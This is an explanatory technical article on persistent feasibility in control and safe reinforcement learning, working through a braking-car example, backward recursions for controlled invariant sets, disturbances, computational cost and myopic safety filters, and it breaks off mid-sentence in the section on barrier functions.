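# Persistent feasibility: keeping a system out of states that are safe now but certain to fail later

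## How a state can be safe now and already lost

A controller has persistent feasibility, also called recursive feasibility, if being able to meet its constraints now guarantees that it will be able to meet them at every later step. Many controllers lack this property. For example, a car can be clear of a wall but moving too fast to stop before hitting it, so the fact that it hasn't crashed yet doesn't show that it will stay safe. Control theorists have studied the problem since the early 1970s. More recently, it has also become a concern in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward.

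The *state* x is the list of numbers that describe the system at one moment and affect its future. The *action* u is what the controller sets at that moment. The *dynamics* is the rule f that turns a state and an action into the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the action from the state. The *constraint* is a condition that the state must satisfy at every step, forever. The *allowed set* is the set of states that satisfy the constraint now.

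### A car and an obstacle

The simplest useful example is a car driving straight at a fixed obstacle. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, supply one with convenient numbers. The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Time moves in steps of 0.1 s, and the action is an acceleration a between −10 and 0 m/s², so the car can brake or coast but not speed up:

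- next d = d − 0.1v
- next v = v + 0.1a, and never below zero, since braking does not put a car into reverse
- constraint: d ≥ 0 at every step

The car satisfies the constraint when it is 3 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. Even under full braking, though, the speed falls by only 1 m/s per step and the distance runs 2.0, 1.1, 0.3, −0.4 m, so the car breaks the constraint at the fourth step, after 0.4 s. The distance lost in a step is a tenth of the speed, and full braking gives the lowest speed at every step, so gentler braking cannot help. Coasting gives 2, 1, 0, −1 m and also breaks the constraint at the fourth step; full braking only lowers the impact speed from 10 m/s to 7 m/s.

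The car needs 0.1 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 5.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. The usual formula for constant braking, v²/(2 × 10), which Yang and colleagues use for the edge of the safe region, gives 5 m. The car needs the extra half metre because it covers each time step at its old speed, and the brake takes effect only afterwards. A stepwise simulation that uses this formula will therefore classify a car 5.2 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s as safe, although under full braking it stops 0.3 m inside the obstacle.

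The decision that makes a crash unavoidable comes well before the 3 m mark. Suppose the car arrives at 6 m, still at 10 m/s. The next distance is 5 m whatever the driver does, because an action changes the speed at once but the distance only a step later. From 5 m, a car at 9.5 m/s can just stop in time, but a car at 10 m/s cannot, so the driver must brake at 5 m/s² or harder at 6 m to avoid a crash. If the driver coasts through this step and then brakes fully, the distance stays positive for seven more steps and turns negative at the eighth. A monitor that checks only the distance would therefore miss the problem for most of a second.

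### Doomed states and the feasible set

A *doomed state* is a state in the allowed set from which every policy eventually violates the constraint. The car is in a doomed state at 10 m/s if its position is 3 m or 5 m.

A state is not lost if it belongs to a *controlled invariant set*, which is a set of allowed states in each of which some available action keeps the next state inside the set. For example, the states in which the car is parked, with v = 0 and any d ≥ 0, form a small controlled invariant set. The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because each state in the union belongs to at least one of the two sets, and an action that keeps the system in that set also keeps it in the union. The union of all controlled invariant sets is therefore the largest one. It is called the *feasible set*, or the viability kernel in part of the literature.

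Some policy satisfies the constraint forever from a given state exactly when that state is in the feasible set. From any state in the set, some action leads to another state in the set, so a policy can keep choosing such actions and visit only allowed states. Conversely, if some policy satisfies the constraint forever from x₀, then the states it visits, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, are all allowed, and from each one an available action leads to the next. These states therefore form a controlled invariant set. The feasible set contains it, so x₀ is feasible. Yang and colleagues prove the same equivalence in different terms.

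Every allowed state is therefore either feasible or doomed. Satisfying the constraint at every step so far does not guarantee that the system can satisfy it at the next. The argument for staying safe requires every state in a set to have an action that keeps the system in that set, and some allowed states have no such action. For example, a car touching the obstacle at d = 0 and moving at 10 m/s is still in the allowed set, but every action takes it to d = −1 m.

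Full braking is clearly the safest action for the car, so a state is feasible if the distance to the obstacle is at least the full-braking distance from the car's speed. The boundary is 5.5 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, 21 m at 20 m/s, and at the obstacle itself for a parked car. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of an online textbook on motion planning, LaValle (2020) derives the same roughly quadratic growth for a point mass with limited thrust. Most systems have no such obvious safest action, so their feasible sets must be calculated by working backwards from the constraint.

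In another of the textbook's examples, where speed is not the main problem, a small aeroplane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The plane cannot stop in the air, so every state inside the cave may be doomed, however wide the corridor is at that point. If so, every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid the entrance is doomed too. By contrast, a car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley can stop and stay there forever. LaValle describes this as being trapped and rightly leaves it out of the definition, since the car is still safe.

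These definitions assume that the current state and the action fully determine the next state. If wind, a slippery road or another driver can also affect it, the definitions must instead require an action that keeps the next state inside the set for every disturbance within stated limits. This requirement can make the feasible set smaller but never larger.

### Persistent feasibility belongs to a controller and its constraints together

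Engineers seldom have the feasible set, so a controller usually relies on a test it can run in the time available. Model predictive control is the standard example. At each step, the controller computes a sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps that minimises an objective function while satisfying constraints on the predicted states. It applies the first action, then repeats the computation from the next state. *Infeasibility* means that no available action passes the test.

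T is the set of states in which the test has a solution. The controller is persistently feasible if the action it chooses in any state in T always leads to a state in T. If the test also includes the real constraint at the current step, as it should, then T is a controlled invariant set and lies within the feasible set.

This definition depends on both the test and the rule for choosing among the actions that pass it. Suppose the test requires only that the next distance not be negative, and the controller brakes as little as the test permits. From 6 m and 10 m/s, the car coasts through 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 m, passing every time, and then no action passes. With the same test and start, a controller that always brakes as hard as it can stops the car with half a metre left, and some action always passes. The first controller also avoids the failure if the test instead requires the next state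 to leave room for a full stop. The car then brakes at 5 m/s² in the first step and fully after that, and comes to rest exactly at the obstacle.

It makes little sense to call a constraint or a controller persistently feasible without naming the other. Even the hard-braking controller has the property only from suitable starting states. Under the crude test, T also includes the car at 3 m and 10 m/s, which no controller can keep safe.

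A stricter condition, which control theorists call strong feasibility, requires every solution that satisfies the constraints, not just the optimal one, to lead back into T. As Yang and colleagues explain, long-term safety then no longer depends on finding the optimum. This helps in practice because a solver may have to stop early and use whatever solution it has found.

### Three failures that look alike

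A controller can return no solution, or a simulated car can crash, for any of three reasons, and each needs a different fix. For the car at 10 m/s, each reason applies at a different distance.

At 3 m, no policy can prevent the collision, only make it less severe. Preventing it would have required changing whatever allowed the car to reach that state.

At 8 m the state is feasible, but the current policy may still fail in it. A policy that always brakes at 5 m/s², half of what the brakes can give, needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s and so hits the obstacle. Full braking would have stopped the car with 2.5 m to spare, so the collision is due to the policy, and a better one would prevent it. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, which kept the car and the obstacle the same throughout, a learned policy was safe from only a small set of states after ten training iterations, and from nearly the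 whole feasible set after ten thousand.

At 20 m both of those policies stop in time, but a controller may still find no solution because its own test is too strict. Yang and colleagues deliberately include such a test. It is a control barrier function, a formula over the state whose sign marks the region where the controller must stay. The function requires d ≥ kv², where the designer chooses the constant k. With k = 0.5, the car must have 50 m at 10 m/s, nine times its real stopping distance. Between 5.5 and 50 m, the test has no solution although a safe action exists. The fix is to change the test, since a better policy would not help.

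The field's vocabulary makes these cases easy to confuse. Yang and colleagues call a state infeasible if no policy satisfies the controller's constraints from it, so whether a state is infeasible depends on the test. The car at 20 m is in an infeasible state under the strict test, though it is in no danger. The paper traces infeasibility to two causes, an imperfectly solved policy and a badly designed constraint, which correspond to the failures at 8 m and 20 m respectively. If nobody notices either failure in time, the car often ends up doomed, as it is at 3 m. A test that is too weak is harmful because it keeps finding solutions in states that are already lost.

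A useful first check is to run the safest known policy from the state in question, on a good model. If it satisfies the constraint and ends somewhere safe to remain, such as at a standstill, the state is feasible, and the fault lies with the original policy or the test. If it fails, the state may still be feasible in general. For this car, however, failure proves that the state is lost, because full braking is the best possible response. A robot moving in two dimensions may be able to swerve around a small obstacle even if it cannot stop in time, as LaValle points out.

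### Where the idea came from

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, looked for feedback control that guarantees that an uncertain system stays in a specified region despite disturbances. Such work covered a finite period. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended it to infinite time. He called a region strongly reachable, another term for controlled invariant, if a control law can keep the system in it for ever from every starting state in the region, whatever the disturbances. He proved that the states from which control can keep the system in a given region for ever form the largest strongly reachable set inside that region.

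Bertsekas also showed in the 1972 paper that if a time-varying control law can keep the system safe, so can a fixed rule from states to actions. The solution is a set of control laws, from which the designer can choose one for its other merits. For example, the car at 6 m can brake at anything from 5 to 10 m/s². He also warned that, unless some technical conditions hold, there may be states from which the system can stay in the region for any finite number of steps but not forever.

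Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theory*, arrived at the same object by studying economies, ecosystems and evolving populations, which nobody steers towards an optimum but which perish if they leave certain bounds. Working in continuous time, he defined the viability kernel as the largest closed set of states within the bounds from which at least one possible path stays in the set for ever. The test for such a set, which he traces to a 1942 theorem of Nagumo, concerns only its boundary: at each boundary point, some available velocity must point inward or along the edge. In the continuous-time version of the car example, the boundary is the curve d = v²/20. Full braking moves the state along this curve, while any gentler braking carries it out of the set. Aubin also proposed an inertia principle, under which a system keeps its controls constant until viability is threatened. Engineers now build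 safety filters that work in much the same way, leaving a controller's actions unchanged until one fails a safety test.

*Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed what was by then a large control literature on the subject, citing 178 references. Its central notion is the positively invariant set, which a system never leaves once it is inside. A controlled invariant set is one that a suitable policy can make positively invariant. According to *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (Blanchini and Miani, 2008), researchers had proposed these methods decades earlier but dropped them because the computers of the time were not powerful enough. The car example may therefore make the problem look too simple. The definition of a feasible set is short, but computing one is hard for a system with many state variables.

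In robotics, a state outside the feasible set is called an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama (2003), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, taking moving obstacles into account. They applied the idea to a robot with limited sensing in a partly unknown place, where the plan has to leave a way out even if an unexpected obstacle appears. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* later connected this work to Aubin's by adapting an algorithm for viability kernels to robot motion. According to that paper, most earlier approximations either ruled out far too much or failed to give a proper guarantee.

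### Why limits on expected cost are not enough

Reinforcement learning researchers took up the question late, partly because their usual way of stating a safety requirement hides it. Each violation incurs a penalty, and the learner maximises reward while keeping the expected total penalty below a limit. The expectation is taken over starting states and any randomness in the system.

Suppose that a collision costs 1 and ends the run, and that the limit on expected cost is 0.02. A policy brakes at 5 m/s², and every run starts at 10 m/s, 99 in 100 from 60 m and one from 8 m. The policy's expected cost is 0.01, which is within the limit, yet it crashes every time it starts from 8 m. Computing the expected cost separately for each state exposes this failure, but the result is 1 at both 8 m and 3 m. Better training would reduce the cost at 8 m to zero, while the cost at 3 m would stay at 1 under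 every policy, so the only remedy is never to enter that state. A learner that relies on expected cost under the current policy therefore cannot distinguish the states it must avoid from those it only needs to handle better.

A limit of exactly zero would answer part of the objection, since a policy with zero expected cost violates the constraint with probability zero. But if even a few of the starting states are certain to fail later, no policy can reach that limit, and the total does not show which states are responsible. Bertsekas had noted in 1972 that the constraint is equivalent to a cost that is zero if the constraint holds for all time and infinite if it fails even once. A finite penalty with an allowance is a different requirement, and a reasonable one for some purposes, but it does not require that the constraint never fail.

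Research on safe reinforcement learning moved gradually towards the stricter definition of feasibility. Yang and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues in 2021 still defined feasible states by a limit on cumulative cost, whereas Yu and colleagues in 2022 required the constraint to hold at every step, indefinitely. The stricter definition requires a number for each state that depends on the best any policy could do from there. One such number is the safety value, which is the worst constraint value the system will meet under the safest policy.

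Learned policies also raise a problem that the older theory did not face. A model predictive controller solves its constrained problem at every step, so its action satisfies that problem's constraints whenever a solution exists. A neural network that maps states to actions has no such guarantee, especially early in training. During training, it may choose an action that leads to certain failure in a state where a safe action is available. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish the feasibility of a state from the feasibility of a policy in that state.

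## Computing which states can be kept safe

Bertsekas (1972) gives a procedure for finding the feasible set when a system has no obvious safest action. The procedure starts with the allowed set and repeatedly deletes states from which no action can keep the system in the remaining set.

### The backward recursion

1. Let S₀ be the allowed set.
2. From Sₖ, delete every state from which no available action leads back into Sₖ. What remains is Sₖ₊₁.
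3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

A state is in Sₖ exactly when some sequence of k actions keeps the system within the constraint for the next k steps. The first round deletes the states from which the system must violate the constraint at the next step, the second deletes those from which it must do so within two steps, and so on. The sets never grow, because no round puts a state back.

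If a round deletes nothing, the remaining set is the feasible set. Every state in it has an action that keeps the system there, so it is a controlled invariant set and lies within the largest one. The recursion also never deletes a feasible state. All feasible states are in S₀. If they are all in Sₖ, each has an action that leads to a feasible state, which is also in Sₖ, so the next round keeps them all. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument in a form that also covers disturbances. The recursion must end on a finite grid because it can delete only finitely many states.

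For the car, let bₖ(v) be the smallest distance that remains at speed v after k rounds. One step costs 0.1v metres whatever the driver does, and full braking leaves the car 1 m/s slower, so

bₖ₊₁(v) = 0.1v + bₖ(v − 1), with b₀ = 0,

where zero replaces v − 1 at speeds below 1 m/s. At 10 m/s the first round leaves a minimum distance of 1.0 m, the second 1.9 m and the third 2.7 m. Each increase is 0.1 m smaller than the one before, until the tenth round reaches 5.5 m, and after that nothing changes. For whole-number speeds the final boundary is v(v + 1)/20.

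The round in which a state is removed also tells us how many steps remain before failure. The state with the car at 3 m and 10 m/s is removed in round four, and the one with the car at 5 m in round eight, because the car hits the obstacle at those steps even under full braking.

### Stopping too early

The recursion approaches the feasible set from outside, so stopping it early leaves some doomed states in the result. Calling a doomed state feasible is a *false-safe error*. At 10 m/s, the boundary after five rounds is 4.0 m from the obstacle instead of the correct 5.5 m, so every car between those distances at that speed is wrongly classified as feasible. After k rounds, the boundary is still short by (v − k)(v − k + 1)/20 metres. Ten rounds are exactly enough at 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s they leave the boundary 5.5 m too close to the obstacle.

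A controller also cannot rely on keeping the car inside an unfinished set, because this may be impossible. S₅ contains the state 4.0 m and 10 m/s. Full braking, the best possible action, takes the car to 3.0 m at 9 m/s, but S₅ requires at least 3.5 m at that speed, so the car leaves the set after one step. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) note in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that, in general, the intermediate sets are usually not invariant and do not yield a controller with a lasting guarantee.

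Sometimes the recursion never finishes. One example is a very crude model of a stick balanced upright. Its lean x doubles at every step, and the controller can push it by up to 1 in either direction, so next x = 2x + u with u between −1 and 1. The constraint is that x stays between −4 and 4. Successive rounds leave leans of up to 2.5, 1.75, 1.375 and 1.1875. The feasible set is the leans of up to 1, and each round halves the excess over 1 without removing it. From 1.1, the strongest push gives 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and then 4.2, which violates the constraint. Every Sₖ therefore contains states that are certain to fail, however many rounds the computer runs. Rungger and Tabuada report that finite termination also fails in one of the most popular settings in control, a linear system whose state and action limits are flat-sided regions around a resting point.

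Even if the recursion never ends, it converges to the feasible set if three conditions hold: the dynamics are continuous, the allowed set includes its boundary, and the set of available actions is bounded and includes its boundary. Suppose a state is in every Sₖ. For each k, some actions lead from it into Sₖ, and each of these sets of actions contains the next. Under the three conditions, at least one action belongs to all of them and so leads to a state in every Sₖ. The limit set is therefore controlled invariant. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) contains a proof of this convergence for systems that a controller steers by switching between modes.

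Without the conditions, the limit can include states from which failure is certain. For example, a machine's operator might pick any whole number at the start, after which a counter runs down from that number and the machine fails at zero. The operator can keep the machine running for any given number of steps by picking a larger number, so the starting state is in every Sₖ, but the machine eventually fails whichever number the operator picks.

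### The set is only as good as the model

The continuous-time formula v²/20 wrongly counts the car at 5.2 m and 10 m/s as a state that can be kept safe. It gives a distance v/20 shorter than the stepped boundary, a gap equal to half the distance the car covers in one time step. A shorter step narrows the gap. With steps of 0.01 s, the stepped boundary at 10 m/s would be 5.05 m.

The true stopping distance depends on the physical car. A car that immediately brakes at 10 m/s² stops in 5.0 m, so the stepped set makes a *false-doomed error* for that car by excluding states between 5.0 and 5.5 m that full braking would keep safe. If the brakes respond 0.1 s late, the car needs 6.0 m and both figures are false-safe. The recursion is exact for the dynamics it is given, so f must include delays in the sensors, the computer and the brakes before the recursion starts.

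Storing the set on a grid adds another error. Suppose the computer rounds each distance to the nearest metre. A car touching the obstacle at 4 m/s moves to −0.4 m, which rounds to 0, so the recursion keeps that state as safe even though the car needs 1.0 m to stop. Always rounding towards the obstacle removes this error, but then each step reduces the stored distance by a full metre while the car is moving, and the boundary at 10 m/s becomes 10 m. With a 0.1 m grid and whole-number speeds, the boundary is 5.5 m again. Sonmez and colleagues generalise this cautious rounding by overestimating where one step can lead and requiring every grid cell that the system might reach to be in the set.

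### Building outwards from a backup policy

A *backup policy* is a policy used only to keep the system safe or make it safe. For the car, this can be constant half braking, at 5 m/s². From a speed of v m/s, where v is a whole number, it stops the car in v(2v + 1)/20 metres, which is 10.5 m at 10 m/s. The states from which the car stops in time form a controlled invariant set, because after one step of half braking the car still has enough distance to stop by continuing to brake at the same rate. Similarly, for any policy on any system, the states from which the policy keeps the system safe at all later times form a controlled invariant set.

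Such a set is valid but smaller than the feasible set. It excludes the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, even though full braking would stop the car in time. Its errors are false-doomed, meaning that it excludes states that could be kept safe.

A designer can enlarge it with the same one-step test, used in the opposite direction. In each round, add every allowed state from which some action leads into the current set. Each new state has an action that leads into the old set, and each old state keeps the action it had, so every set in the sequence is controlled invariant. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) uses the names outside-in for the deleting method and inside-out for the growing one. For the car at 10 m/s they give these minimum distances:

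| Rounds | Outside-in, from the allowed set (m) | Inside-out, from half braking (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.55 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.95 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.75 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 5.95 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.55 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

After five rounds, the computation has shown that a car at 10 m/s is doomed below 4.0 m and feasible at 6.75 m or more. It has not yet classified the distances in between.

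A filter or monitor that decides whether to allow an action needs the inner set, because mistaking a doomed state for a safe one leads to a crash, whereas the opposite mistake causes some unnecessary braking. Showing that a state is doomed requires the outer set. If a crash started from a state outside that set, no retraining would have prevented the crash from that state, and the engineer should look at how the system got there.

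If there is no backup policy to start from, the computation can start from a resting state. Rungger and Tabuada describe this method for linear systems without disturbances. It begins with the single state at rest and adds the states that can reach it in one step, two steps and so on. For the stick, this gives safe leans of up to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. The computation can stop at any of these bounds and still give a valid answer. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, draw the same contrast between outer sets that are not invariant and inner sets that are. However, growing a set in this way finds only states from which the system can reach the starting set. If an aeroplane can circle for ever in either of two valleys but cannot cross between them, a set grown from one valley will never include the other.

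Rungger and Tabuada also show how to make the outside-in recursion end with a valid inner set. They keep a state only if some action lands inside the current set by a margin of at least ρ, and they stop once a round trims the set by no more than ρ. For the stick with ρ = 0.1, the bound falls from 4 to 2.45, 1.675, 1.29, 1.09 and 0.997, and the last round trims less than 0.1. Every state in the fifth set has an action that lands at least 0.1 inside the fourth, and therefore inside the fifth. The resulting set is usable after five rounds and leaves out only 0.3 per cent of the feasible leans, whereas the plain recursion would never finish. A larger margin ends the computation sooner but leaves out more feasible states.

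### Disturbances and random noise

Accounting for disturbances within known limits changes one line of the recursion, so that a state is kept only if a single action leads back into the current set for every disturbance within those limits. The same action must work for all of them because the controller acts before it knows which disturbance will occur. For example, if a pedestrian may step left or right, a car needs one action that works in both cases, even if swerving right would handle one and swerving left the other.

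Suppose the car's brakes deliver between 80 and 100 per cent of the braking the driver demands. In the worst case the speed falls by only 0.8 m/s per step, and the boundary at 10 m/s moves from 5.5 m to 6.76 m. A disturbance can also empty the set. If the obstacle may move up to 5 cm towards the car at every step, a parked car that cannot reverse will eventually touch it. On a road 100 m long, the recursion deletes the last state after about 2,000 rounds. This result is correct, so the car needs a reverse gear or the designer needs a better bound on the obstacle's movement.

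Random noise is harder to handle when its size has no upper limit. The normal distribution, the usual model of measurement and process noise, gives some probability to errors of any size, so there may be no state from which any action is certain to keep the system in the set. If every step carries even a one-in-a-million chance of a violation whatever the controller does, the chance of staying safe for ever is zero. At ten steps a second, a million steps take about 28 hours, and the chance of lasting that long is about 37 per cent.

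With noise, each state has a probability of staying safe instead of simply being in or out of the feasible set. Let p₀ be 1 for allowed states and 0 for the rest. For an allowed state, pₖ₊₁ is the expected value of pₖ at the next state under the action that maximizes it. For all other states, pₖ₊₁ is 0. Then pₖ is the greatest probability with which any policy can keep the system safe for k steps, and it never increases as k grows. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) contains a proof that such a sequence converges to a unique largest solution, which corresponds to the feasible set in the version without noise.

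Suppose the car's brakes have a one in ten chance of not responding at all at each step. At 1 m/s, the car stops the first time the brakes work, and it travels another 0.1 m each time they fail. The probability of staying safe is 0.9 from a distance of 0.1 m, 0.99 from 0.2 m and 0.999 from 0.3 m. No distance makes it 1, since the brakes could fail any number of times in a row. A moving car therefore counts as feasible only if the designer accepts some risk.

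Setting a threshold does not restore persistent feasibility. Suppose the rule requires the probability of staying safe to be at least 0.99. The car at 0.2 m meets it, but one brake failure takes the car to 0.1 m, where no action can. A controller that runs such a test at every step needs a planned response for states where no action passes, because bad luck can lead to one even if every earlier action passed.

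### What the computation costs

For a linear system with flat-sided limits, every set in the recursion is a polytope, a region with flat faces, so a computer can handle infinitely many states with a finite list of inequalities. The "some action" condition takes the most computation because it adds the action's variables to the inequalities, and removing them tends to produce more faces in each round. For sets that are unions of polytopes, Rungger and Tabuada give a worst case in which the work grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

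The computation gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Fiacchini and Alamir point out that a box in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but about a million corners, so a method that visits every corner is impractical. They avoid constructing the intermediate sets and use linear programming, a fast standard method, to check whether the starting shape fits inside an enlarged version of itself. On a system with 20 state variables and 10 action variables, they approximated the largest invariant set in under two seconds.

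Fiacchini and Alamir's title calls the problem easy, which is compatible with the hardness result in Villanueva and Houska's *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026) because the two papers address different problems. Fiacchini and Alamir choose a convenient starting shape and accept whatever valid inner set it yields. Villanueva and Houska ask whether an arbitrary polytope, described by its inequalities, is controlled invariant. One corner from which no action leads back inside is enough to prove that it isn't, but that corner may be hard to find among exponentially many. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can always decide the question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the description. Computing the largest invariant subset exactly is at least as hard, since the result would show whether the original polytope was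 invariant.

The same check is easy when the designer has a list of the set's corners, as Gutman and Cwikel showed in 1986. If every corner has an action that keeps the next state inside the set, so does every other point, because each point is a weighted average of the corners and the same weighted average of their actions keeps its next state inside. Anyone verifying a supplied safe set should therefore ask for its corners as well as its inequalities, if the list is short enough to write down.

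These are worst cases, and particular systems may be much easier. But *Robust MPC for Large-scale Linear Systems* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that computing a set that stays invariant under disturbances is, in practice, almost always intractable for systems with five or more state variables. This is based on experience, without a supporting benchmark. Fiacchini and Alamir's 20-variable result does not refute it, because they left disturbances out.

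For nonlinear systems the general method is a grid. With 100 values per variable, the car needs 10,000 cells, and a system with six state variables needs a million million. Many grid methods store a number in each cell instead of a yes or no. Let h(x) be positive when x violates the constraint, so h = −d for the car. Starting from V₀ = h, each round computes

Vₖ₊₁(x) = the larger of h(x) and the smallest Vₖ(next x) that any action can reach.

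The result is the safety value. At 10 m/s it is −2.5 for the car at 8 m, which can stop with 2.5 m to spare, and 0.3 for the car at 5.2 m. The states with Vₖ at or below zero are exactly Sₖ, so this recursion finds the same sets as before and also gives each state a margin. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time version, in which a partial differential equation replaces the rounds. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), it yields approximately the largest safe set, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Control barrier functions need less computation but generally certify only an inner set, and they are hard to construct for nonlinear systems. Neural networks can replace the grid, but they lose the guarantee.

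Some systems have a structure that makes most of this computation unnecessary. If the car can be kept safe at one distance and speed, it can also be kept safe at a greater distance or a lower speed. So we only need to store the minimum safe distance for each speed, which we can find by repeatedly halving the search range. Sonmez and colleagues apply this idea to any system with such an ordering, which they call a monotone system. One of their test cases is adaptive cruise control, where the state is the gap to the car in front and the speeds of the two cars. On a grid of a billion cells, their method took 17 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the best version of the older method took 126 seconds. Their largest grids, of 10¹⁴ cells, took between 8 and 70 seconds.

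Despite this speed, the number of cells needed for a given resolution still grows with the number of variables. With three variables, 10¹⁴ cells allow about 46,000 values per variable. The largest five-variable grid that Sonmez and colleagues report has 10¹¹ cells, or about 160 values per variable, and took 5 seconds. The ordering also no longer holds if the car may swerve, because being further to the left is better in some situations and worse in others.

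For a left turn across traffic, Sonmez and colleagues computed one safe set for letting the first oncoming car pass and another for turning ahead of the second, and required the state to be in both. But the intersection of two controlled invariant sets, unlike their union, need not be controlled invariant. If an obstacle ahead requires hard braking while a truck close behind requires gentle braking, each set has a safe action but no single action is safe for both. They therefore claim no guarantee for the combination. Their controller also only penalizes leaving the sets, so it could leave them even if the intersection were controlled invariant.

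### What a learner gains from a set computed in advance

A set that took hours to compute can still be worth computing if a learning system uses it thousands of times. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, measured the benefit on a simulated chemical reactor. The state is the concentration of a reactant and the reactor temperature, which must stay between 345 and 355 K. The action is the coolant temperature. The reaction can release heat faster than the coolant removes it. As a result, many states within the limits are certain to leave them later. The feasible set covers the whole permitted temperature range but only part of the permitted concentration range.

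Bo and colleagues computed this set first and used it in three ways during training. The learner received 10,000 points for each step that ended inside the set and lost 1,000 for each step that ended outside. Every training episode began inside the set. When an action led out of the set, the simulator restored the previous state so that the learner could try again. A comparison learner used the same algorithm and number of episodes, but the physical limits replaced the set in all three roles.

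They then tested each policy on 10,000 episodes of 200 steps and counted an episode as a failure if the state left the feasible set:

| Failures (%) by number of training episodes | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that used the set | 8.42 | 8.30 | 6.55 | 5.52 | 4.84 |
| Comparison learner | 34.30 | 25.84 | 19.83 | 16.56 | 14.58 |

The learner that used the set did better after 10,000 episodes than the other did after 50,000, though the gap between them narrowed with training, from 26 percentage points to 10. Counting departures from the set somewhat favours the first learner, because its reward punished them, while the other was penalised only for breaking a physical limit. But the count is a fair measure of long-term safety, because this was the largest set that can be kept safe, so leaving it makes an eventual violation certain. It is harder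 to tell what caused the improvement, because the reward, the starting states and the resets all changed together.

Using the set during training did not make the policy keep the system inside it. The failure rate averaged 8.42 per cent, which is far from safe, and ranged from 0.02 to 13.90 per cent over 20 training runs with identical settings.

Bo and colleagues therefore added a supervisor during operation that predicts the next state and allows an action only if that state is in the set. Otherwise the learner immediately trains further, and if it still finds no safe action within a fixed number of attempts, the supervisor takes one from a precomputed table. The state never left the set in 10,000 episodes. With an exact model, this follows from the definition of a controlled invariant set and is little evidence of how good the learner is, since random actions checked by the same supervisor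 would have been just as safe. The extra training did improve the policy, which failed in 7.91 per cent of episodes without the supervisor before the training and 0.02 per cent after it.

Repeating the study with bounded disturbances required a smaller, robust set. Training with that set gave a failure rate of 6.41 per cent. The supervisor now had to solve an optimisation problem for the worst disturbance before it approved an action, which took about 0.2 seconds of the 6 seconds available per step. With this check there were again no failures. When the supervisor tested only the undisturbed prediction, 28 of the 10,000 episodes left the set. The robust set alone was not enough, because a disturbance can push the plant just outside the boundary when the prediction puts it just inside.

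Bo and colleagues could compute the largest invariant set because the reactor has only two state variables. On a system that small, the set already supplies a safe action for every feasible state, so learning is needed only for other aims, such as yield. Their method also works with a smaller invariant set, which is usually the only kind available for a larger system. A training reward based on a smaller set would also penalize some safe actions.

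## How filters that check only the next step run out of actions or stop the system

A *safety filter* checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces it if it fails a safety test. The most common design applies the available action closest to the proposed one among those that pass. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the available actions u, subject to b(next x) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x).

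The barrier function b is nonnegative on the set where the system must stay. The constant γ, above 0 and at most 1, is the largest fraction of b that one step may use up, so with γ = 0.2, b may shrink by at most a fifth per step. If b starts nonnegative and some action passes the filter at every step, b never becomes negative. Schoellig and colleagues describe a slightly more general form. The filter works with any controller. An early example in deep reinforcement learning is the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues (2018).

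A *myopic filter* has a test or objective that covers only the next step. The minimal-change filter is myopic in both respects. Its test may leave it with no action to apply, and its objective can stop the system or make corrections larger than necessary.

### When no action passes

For the braking car, the simplest barrier function is the distance d. With γ = 1, the test requires the next distance to be at least zero. Braking changes only the distances after that one, so the test accepts either every action or none.

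If the car starts 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and the controller never proposes braking, the filter first rejects an action at 0 m, where every action fails. Braking would have had to start at least half a second earlier to avoid a collision. A smaller γ doesn't help, because the filter rejects actions earlier but still has none it can accept. With γ = 0.1, the test becomes d ≥ v, so at 10 m/s the filter rejects every action whenever the car is closer than 10 m.

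The logs of such a filter show no corrections, then a step where the solver finds no solution. An engineer who reads only the first part could easily conclude that the policy is safe.

The remedy is to test something that the action changes immediately, such as speed. A filter that requires the next state to be in the feasible set always finds an action. It first intervenes at 6 m and has no margin from then on, so brakes slightly weaker than the model assumes would cause a collision.

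#### Barriers that ignore the limits of the brakes

Without the feasible set, a designer can add speed to the barrier by a formula. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, do this for a simulated quadrotor, whose next position, like the car's, does not depend on the current command. Their barrier is the clearance to the obstacle minus 0.6 seconds times the speed of approach. For the car this gives b = d − 0.6v, and an acceleration a leads to

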